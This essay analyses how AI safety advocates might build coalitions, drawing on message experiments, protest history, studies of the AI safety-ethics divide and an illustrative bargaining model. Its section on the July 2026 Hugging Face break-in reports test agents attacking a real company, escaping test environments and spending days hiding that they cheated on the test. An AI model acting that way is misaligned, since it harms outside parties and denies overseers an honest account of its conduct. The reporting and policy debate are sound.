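Safety advocates are few, and the AI industry has far more money. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that advocates will never match the industry's power unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. McCoy expects Congress to pass AI laws regardless and thinks the groups that organize will shape them. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but thinks advocates have to take "side roads" to that issue, through people's worries about their children and nearby data centers.

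Some everyday concerns also resemble loss of control on a small scale. If a company can't stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager to self-harm, it doesn't fully control the model. A hiring system that rejects women against its developer's wishes is a failure of the same kind.

Concerns about jobs and surveillance are connected to AI safety in a different way. As AI takes over work and decisions, people may lose the bargaining power and oversight that let them object, a process safety researchers call gradual disempowerment. Opposition to data centers has the weakest connection to safety, because a developer can address complaints about noise and water use by moving the building or changing the cooling system without making the models any safer.

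A wide alliance could also draw on agreement across party lines. Two in three Americans think the government has done too little to control AI, with almost no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The survey ran in February and March, before the autumn campaign, according to the results in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

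### The case against

Leicht makes the fullest objection in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. People join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they judge its success by whether it wins those demands. But the useful demands in AI safety keep changing with the technology. A movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable.

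Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. AI safety advocates can't track the risk of extinction this way, and Leicht expects easier causes to take its place, such as hostility to big companies or worries about the environment.

Leicht draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints around a single demand and won. But those people were hard to rally around another issue, and UKIP, the party that had pushed for the referendum, did badly in the following years. The example is a reason to avoid building a permanent movement, but it is also a fairly good argument for a temporary alliance.

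An organised movement may also look artificial. Leicht thinks the opposition to the 2025 moratorium would have carried less weight if safety funders had spent the previous year building it.

Another danger is that the cause becomes associated with one party. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, used to work on environmental policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he warns that American climate politics became polarised and that AI safety must avoid the same result "at all costs". Avoiding it may be getting harder after a midterm campaign in which AI-sceptic groups mostly attacked Republicans. A safety group that allies with unions, environmentalists and civil-rights campaigners may look like another Democratic organisation, whatever its members believe.

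The partners may also misunderstand one another. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a group of people who unite around a word they use to mean different things, and who benefit from leaving the difference vague. Critch's original example was "consciousness", but "safety" fits too. A parent, a civil-rights lawyer and a lab researcher can all march for safe AI, but they will find out they disagree when someone drafts a bill and has to decide whether "safe" means age checks, bias tests or a limit on training.

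Some safety advocates have a more basic objection. They think only drastic measures, such as an international halt to frontier development, would help much. They also think politicians won't agree to such measures without understanding what superintelligence would mean, which they won't learn from anger about electricity bills.

### How each side answers

Supporters of a wide alliance can reply that it can't push the risk of extinction off the agenda, because that risk isn't on the agenda now. Transformer points out that extinction came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to interest the public in AI risk.

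PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solution, a pause. Agreeing on a specific demand is safer for a coalition than agreeing on a vague word, but it doesn't remove the risk of a split. Someone who wants a pause to protect jobs and someone who wants one to prevent extinction would probably disagree about when to end it.

Opponents of such alliances can reply that safety advocates don't need other causes to win public support. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that voters will accept safety rules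 only as part of a package with other causes.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because Leicht also accepts allies. Leicht recommends a mix of separate organisations, each speaking for a particular group on a particular issue. The model is Encode, which combined its youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Leicht rejects a single popular movement that tries to speak for everyone. Sherman wants something much closer to such a movement, and complains that AI safety is a set of "islands" that need connecting.

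### What the message studies measured

Supporters of a wide alliance often rely on research into which messages make people act. The main American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

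This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works, because someone who finds all four persuasive still has to call one the least compelling. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can lower a theme's ranking. This happened to mental health because of a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality.

Trippenbach and colleagues also slightly overstate the result when their summary calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. It came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. The public therefore seems open to some messages about catastrophe, and advocates may do better talking about engineered viruses than about extinction.

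Jobs may be a less useful theme than their top ranking suggests. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The main British evidence comes from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes an experiment in which each group of participants reads about a different harm. The researchers then compare what people say they would do and what they actually do, such as signing a petition. If the researchers assign participants to groups at random, differences between the groups probably come from the messages. According to the proposal, messages that work in an experiment may still fail in a real campaign.

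The resulting study of 3,467 British adults appeared in March 2026. The message about extinction reportedly scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harms. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that scores are relative to the best message, in which case the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation.

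Extinction ranked last in both experiments, which is fairly good evidence that it is a poor opening message for the general public. The results differ on what should replace it, since jobs ranked first in the United States but only reached the middle of the scale in Britain.

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a survey report by the consultancy Teneo, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control worried the British public and politicians more than jobs did. In a Clearer Thinking survey of 16 AI concerns, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

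These surveys are consistent with the experiments, because people can worry about something without wanting to march about it, and they might take "loss of control" to mean a chatbot that ignores instructions as easily as the end of humanity. Authoritarian control looks like a promising subject for an alliance, because it worries both safety advocates and people who campaign on surveillance.

Advocates of a wide alliance also cite Seismic Foundation surveys that reportedly showed concern about losing control of AI falling from 67% to 36% in two years, despite warnings about extinction. The comparison looks unreliable. The survey behind Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single survey can't measure a fall, so the 67% must come from a different one, perhaps with other questions or countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of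 whom work for Seismic, cited the same 2025 survey when they wrote that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%.

The message research may also be out of date. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A year later, a poll covering at least 15 countries put AI ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). The questions and countries differed, so the two polls can't show how much concern grew.

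Both experiments also took place before the summer of 2026, when labs disclosed that models had escaped from their test environments. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They think the 1983 film *The Day After* changed minds about nuclear war because millions of viewers remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, real escapes might make loss of control easier to imagine, so the experiments are worth repeating.

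### Marches and town meetings

Protests about advanced AI are growing from a very low base. When Altman visited London in May 2023, two or three protesters heckled him outside the lecture hall. In February 2026, a march in London drew about 500 people according to Future Humanism, or about 300 by another estimate. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town reportedly gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

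The comparison is a little unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. Neighbours of a proposed data center can also win, because a local official has to approve or reject the project on a known date, whereas the marchers in San Francisco wanted company leaders to promise to pause if everyone else did. Safety advocates could copy the neighbours' method without taking up their cause, for instance by filling the room when a state committee votes on an audit bill.

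Larger protests bring a risk of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. Leicht fears that opponents will blame the whole field for the worst thing anyone in the movement does.

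Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radical protesters can raise a subject's profile or discredit everyone associated with it. Her example of the first is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, but more moderate groups then made progress on the same issue. Leicht replies that moderates benefit only if people can tell them apart from the radicals, which is difficult when they share funders. Insulate Britain's roadblocks were also very different from violent acts such as throwing a firebomb.

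### The hardest test: AI ethics

Safety advocates and the AI ethics community both want governments to restrain AI companies, but ethics researchers have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint from the engineering side that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model.

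The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This result is reassuring about the public, but it doesn't show whether existential risk distracts funders and legislators, who have limited money and time.

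Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two fields work together:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025.
2. They searched for 216 keywords typical of safety or ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442.
3. They classed authors as "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if their papers matched only one field's keywords, and as "mixed" if they matched both.
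4. They mapped who had written papers with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

In one study, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If authors who worked in only one of the two fields had chosen partners at random, about 50% would have, so chance alone doesn't explain the divide.

However, the 83.1% seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the authors on the map and are the most likely to connect the fields. Among safety authors, 73.5% of collaborations were with other safety authors, or 2.77 for every one with an ethics author. Among ethics authors, 68.2% were with other ethics authors, or 2.14 for every one with a safety author. Adding these ratios gives 4.91 collaborations within a field for every one across the divide, and 4.91 out of 5.91 is 83.1%, an exact match if the calculation ignores mixed authors. Many mixed authors may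 have only a passing interest in the second field, since one keyword was enough to put them in that group.

A few well-connected authors link AI safety and AI ethics. The top 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. Academic networks generally depend on prolific people, so this link may not be unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of authors were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

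Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what researchers write about the other field. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and labs. A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. One score was for how seriously the paper engaged with the other field, and the other was for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sorted the papers into four ways of handling the divide:

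| Approach | Engages with the other field | Combines ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: discrediting the other side | Yes | No | 32 |
| Disengagement: leaving the other side alone | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: working side by side on separate agendas | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging: working on shared problems while being open about disagreements | Yes | Yes | 59 |

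Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but that figure exaggerates the estrangement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, yet a paper on image recognition gets the label just for never mentioning ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its explanations and revised some of their own.

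Few AI safety or AI ethics papers were openly hostile to the other field, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely to be confrontational. The two fields also share several research problems. Researchers in both doubt that common tests of AI measure what they are supposed to. Both groups study open-weight models, though safety researchers worry more about misuse and ethics researchers worry more about who holds power. Safeguards can also conflict, as when methods for reducing toxic speech make a model biased against marginalised groups.

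Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on problems like these. They leave open whether the two communities could or should merge and say that some disagreements are worth keeping.

Neither study measured political cooperation. People who don't write papers together can still oppose the same proposal, as groups from both communities did with the 2025 moratorium.

### One bill at a time

Independent auditing looks like the best subject for a bill that both communities could support. Ethics researchers have spent years developing audits for bias, safety advocates want outside checks for dangerous abilities, and neither group trusts companies to examine themselves. A single law could give auditors access to models and protection from lawsuits, and make companies publish the results. It could also require tests for both discrimination and catastrophic misuse, so the two groups wouldn't have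 to agree on which was worse.

There is some evidence that voters would support such a bill for different reasons. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. A later round introduced the policies as necessary because companies weren't taking safety seriously. If the first round used similar wording, it probably raised support. Still, the finding suggests that advocates can recruit people to a frontier safety bill without first persuading them that AI might kill everyone.

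Alliances for a single purpose have a better record than merged movements. Safety advocates, unions and children's groups helped defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and a similar mix supported California's SB 53 without merging or agreeing on which harm mattered most. A merged movement would also lose the persuasive effect of separate groups reaching the same position.

Data centers are probably the worst fit of the causes safety advocates could add, though they are the most tempting. An advocate who supports a local ban because of water use, without believing that argument, gives opponents an easy way to attack everything else the advocate says. Another of the six policies in the Engagious research would give citizens more say over data centers. Safety advocates could honestly support that without taking a side on any particular data center.

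## What holds a coalition together when trade-offs shift?

Even an alliance for a single bill can fall apart before the vote. Each member joined because supporting the bill looked better than staying out, and that judgment can change within weeks if an AI system causes harm, share prices fall or one party wins an election. A small model helps separate these causes.

### A model with invented numbers

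Suppose a coalition is bargaining over a rule whose strictness, $s$, runs from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest version anyone proposes). Each member gains

$$a s - c s^2 + t$$

Here $a$ is the value the member puts on safety, $c$ is its cost in lost growth, and $t$ is any side payment the member receives. Costs depend on $s^2$ because the first safeguards often sacrifice little growth and the last ones sacrifice much more. A member stays if its gain is at least $o$, the gain it expects from leaving. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real group.

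Advocates start with $a=10$, $c=2$ and $o=3$. Startups start with $a=3$, $c=5$ and $o=0$. Neither gets a side payment. At a strictness of 0.32, advocates gain about 3, just enough to keep them in the coalition. At 0.60, startups gain 1.8 in safety and lose 1.8 in growth, so they will accept nothing stricter. Any rule between 0.32 and 0.60 keeps both groups. Startups gain most at 0.30, so they will push for the weak end of the range.

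| Change, each added to the last | Advocates need at least | Startups accept at most | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.32 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Startups' growth stakes double ($c=10$) | 0.32 | 0.30 | No |
| Startups get a side payment ($t=0.5$) | 0.32 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Advocates expect better terms later ($o=5$) | 0.56 | 0.42 | No |

A side payment of about 0.07 would have repaired the first breakdown, but repairing the second would have taken a total of about 1.5, more than twenty times as much. If the startups' growth stakes had not doubled, the coalition could have survived the advocates' higher expectations, but only with a rule between 0.56 and 0.60.

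The value of leaving, $o$, depends on what a group expects to happen after it leaves. Suppose advocates who leave will eventually win either a rule of strictness 0.8 or nothing. An $o$ of 3 then means they give themselves about a 45% chance of winning, and an $o$ of 5 means about 75%.

### What did the Hugging Face break-in change?

An incident might make everyone value safety more. If it raised the startups' $a$ from 3 to 5 after their growth stakes had doubled, they would accept a strictness of 0.50 instead of 0.30, and the coalition would hold without a side payment.

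The July 2026 break-in was serious enough to test this. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and roughly 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face. Painter said the agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

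Companies drew opposite conclusions from the incident, which gave Anthropic a reason to ask for more oversight and open-source companies a reason to organise. The open letter and the alliance for open models both appeared within about a week of the news. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, interprets them as an effort to head off a government crackdown. Anthropic joined neither, and Amodei said he wouldn't support a ban on open weights but wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability, open or closed, before release. The open-source companies had defended open models for years, so their response isn't evidence that they now valued safety less.

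Even the head of a company attacked by a rogue AI model asked for fairly little regulation. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents. He did not endorse a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model that had escaped control. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that six weeks later he was arguing that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient.

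OpenAI's change of position is the best documented, but it began before the break-in. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, turned to the states because the industry's preferred federal legislation was stuck. OpenAI then endorsed Illinois' approach, including mandatory audits, which pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin of Encode. Lehane (2026) welcomed the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on 15 July, days before the break-in became public.

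OpenAI asked for more regulation after the break-in. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. The incident may well explain the urgency, but OpenAI had accepted audits before the break-in, when the light federal law it preferred began to look unlikely. In the model, the law's worsening prospects lower $o$, the value of holding out, but do not necessarily raise $a$.

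Senators reacted to a resignation as well as to the hack. In September Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. According to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the senators' main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race between labs could end in human extinction. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

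Cruz joined these talks after leading the push for the 2025 moratorium. The draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws, a goal Cruz had held all along. Cruz may have come to see AI as more dangerous, or may have been willing to accept stronger federal regulation in exchange for preemption.

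Other senators worried about both safety and growth. At a hearing on 30 September, Liu reports, the Democrat Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down might hand China an advantage. The Republican Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but no pause. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents run loose. Concern about China therefore made a strict rule harder for members of both parties to support, although some of them questioned the premise.

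### Has growth made members less willing?

The clearest sign that growth had become more important came well before these incidents. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the top AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and started talking about growth and beating China. This change in their public statements came two months after Trump took office, so the companies may have been adapting to a new audience rather than to higher costs.

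Rising investment should make companies more resistant to strict rules, because delays cost more when more money is at stake. It should also affect politicians. AI helped the American economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% between July and September 2026, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026), and millions of ordinary people own AI shares through their pensions. Leicht similarly argued in the 2025 essay *The Devil You Know* that Nvidia drives so much of the growth in the economy and the stock market that its influence on the White House reaches well beyond the officials who handle AI.

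Nvidia's position did not soften after the break-in. In September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that no new laws were needed (Stanciuc 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). But OpenAI and xAI, which also had a lot to lose, supported Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced models, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. A lab might accept a slowdown that also binds its rivals, while a company that sells chips to all of them would lose sales.

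The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterms, as investors feared that the new Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 9% and the rival chipmaker AMD 17%.

The fall is evidence of what investors expected, but it isn't evidence that any coalition member changed its position. The index closed nearly 12% below its record of 6 October, so it had already lost about 7% before that day. NPR also mentions doubts that AI investments would pay off soon, and fears that Democrats would target Elon Musk's companies. Politicians might become more cautious if the losses continue, but the House members who wanted tougher federal rules published their two plans only two weeks after the fall.

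### Expecting a better offer

The evidence that expectations rose (a higher $o$ in the model) is stronger. Trahan, who had co-written the June draft, was asking for much more after the midterms.

Waiting had already brought better offers. The Senate's September draft included a duty of care and a power to block models, which were not among the main duties in the House's June draft. But the chance of passing a law also matters, and Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could still veto a strict one. If advocates took this risk seriously, their $o$ should have risen by less than the election results alone would suggest.

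Their opponents can be overconfident too. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht describes safety advocates waiting for the Tech Right to fail politically, while the Tech Right wondered why it should compromise when it had all the leverage. If the startups' growth stakes are set back to 5 and they now expect a gain of 0.2 from leaving, they will accept a strictness of at most 0.52, while hopeful advocates still demand 0.56. Both would prefer a rule of 0.54 to no rule, but the deal fails because each group expects to be stronger next year, and they can't both be right.

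A boom in AI could also raise safety advocates' expectations. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of the leading labs to become very rich when their companies go public, and expects many of them to spend money on AI policy. Growth would then make companies less willing to accept a strict rule and advocates more confident of winning one, which would widen the gap between them.

### Four ways to hold a deal together

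**Size thresholds** exempt small companies. In the model, an exempt startup faces a strictness of 0 and has no reason to leave the coalition. But in California, exemptions didn't satisfy startups that built on a covered company's models. Thresholds also leave some risks uncovered. Perrigo notes that many people estimate open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, so a cheaper model below the threshold may soon do what only covered models could do before.

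A threshold based on capability, which both OpenAI and Amodei favour, would deal with this problem. But developers would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it, so even exempt companies might have to pay for testing.

**Review dates** limit how long a coalition member is bound by a bad deal. If Congress had passed the June House draft that Roll Call described, its three-year override of state laws would have ended in 2029, after Trump left office. Advocates who backed the draft would have given up less than under a permanent override, because they could have accepted the federal duties at once and pressed for stronger state laws later.

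The disadvantage is that everyone has to bargain again, and members may spend the years before then preparing for that fight. The default also matters if Congress does nothing at the deadline, because opponents of the override can win by blocking a new law if it lapses, while companies can win by blocking repeal if it continues. Safety groups opposed the June draft despite its time limit, and they had some reason for caution, because a later Congress could extend the override.

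**Public computing** is a side payment to startups and researchers. It would be most useful when the two sides are already close, as in the model's first breakdown. Open-source companies value computing. After the break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of it and for full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). But Hugging Face was demanding compensation and didn't offer to support a law in return.

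A public computing programme needs money every year, while a safety law stays in force until someone repeals it. Legislators could cut the budget once they no longer needed the startups' support, and startups could take the computing time and then lobby against the law.

**Agreeing on one bill at a time** lets members leave their other disagreements unsettled. California has recently returned to outside auditing in small steps. LaCasse describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets a date of 1 January 2028 for a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Neither law contains the shutdown requirement that caused so much trouble in SB 1047.

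Those dates also show how slow this approach can be. It rules out some useful trades as well. Suppose an audit law would leave safety advocates 4 points better off and unions 1 point worse off, counting the time and political favours unions would spend on it. A law on workplace surveillance would do the reverse. If the groups consider each law separately, one of them will always refuse. If they support both, each ends up 3 points better off.

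### What the model leaves out

In the model, everyone trusts the deal. Suppose instead that advocates accept a rule of strictness 0.42, worth about 3.8 to them if enforced and nothing otherwise, but think there is only a 70% chance that the government will enforce it. The rule is then worth about 2.7 to them, less than their original $o$ of 3, so they leave. A past betrayal can therefore break a coalition by lowering trust, even if nobody's interests have changed.

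It also treats rules as if they differed only in strictness. Constantin reports that David Sacks, who opposes an approval process, argues that product liability already disciplines the labs. Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, wants companies to pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." The two would be far apart on a scale of strictness, but they might agree on parts of a liability law. Such a law could lose the support of open-source developers, who fought SB 1047 partly because of its liability rules.

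Party loyalty and identity don't fit into the formula. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that the Tech Right attacked safety advocates so often, even though many populists are more hostile to technology, because the advocates had no Republican senators on their side. Attacking them carried little political risk. Dismissing worries about jobs or children would have started a fight with powerful Republicans. If Leicht is right, more Republican allies might have ended the attacks, but a weaker safety rule wouldn't have.

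### One safety organisation or many?

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht argues that many separate safety organisations, each with its own politics and reputation, should build alliances with different groups. One reason is that an organisation that appeals to one ally may put off another. A union may want to work with a group that is sceptical of technology and protective of existing jobs, while a security official preparing for an AI disaster may distrust that same group as a left-wing opponent of progress.

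According to Leicht, today's groups are similar because a few funders supported people from the same small communities, who copied whatever had worked elsewhere. This was efficient when hardly anyone else took advanced AI seriously, but it also meant that groups shared the blame for one another's failures. For example, some groups took a risk by backing SB 1047, and Leicht thinks most safety organisations suffered when it failed.

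If groups in a coalition had more distinct identities, one could take a risk without endangering the rest. Leicht suggests that founding a pro-Trump safety organisation in 2023 would have looked like a good bet by 2025. If Trump had lost, the damage would have fallen mainly on that organisation. National identity matters too, since Cruz was able to portray GovAI, a British research centre, as a foreign agent. That attack wouldn't work against a plainly American group.

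Leicht also wants each organisation to do fewer jobs. Many convey expert opinion, research policy, lobby officials and campaign in public, and each job can get in the way of the others. Scientists who appear beside a lobbying campaign stop looking neutral. Campaigners who work with researchers have to be more careful, which might make their campaigns less effective.

Leicht recommends that safety groups disagree in public, even when doing so hurts them, and warns against staging disagreements. Even separate groups can be easy to portray as one campaign, as Encode and the Secure AI Project were because they shared a law firm in Nebraska.

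*The Flood* adds that future donors disagree about policy. Some want labs to keep their most advanced models in-house, others think public release is the only way to make them safe, and some favour nationalisation. A few large organisations can't represent all these views. Leicht admits that more groups would mean more conflict, but welcomes some of it, because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best and a united movement could get the wrong one adopted.

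Having many groups makes a deal easier to reach but may weaken its terms. Suppose one safety group has an $o$ of 3 and another has 5. A negotiator who offers a strictness of 0.35 wins over the first group and can then tell undecided legislators that safety advocates support the bill, even though the second group wanted at least 0.56. The groups could prevent this by privately agreeing on a minimum, but they would then be acting as a single organisation again, and opponents would have good reason to treat them as one.
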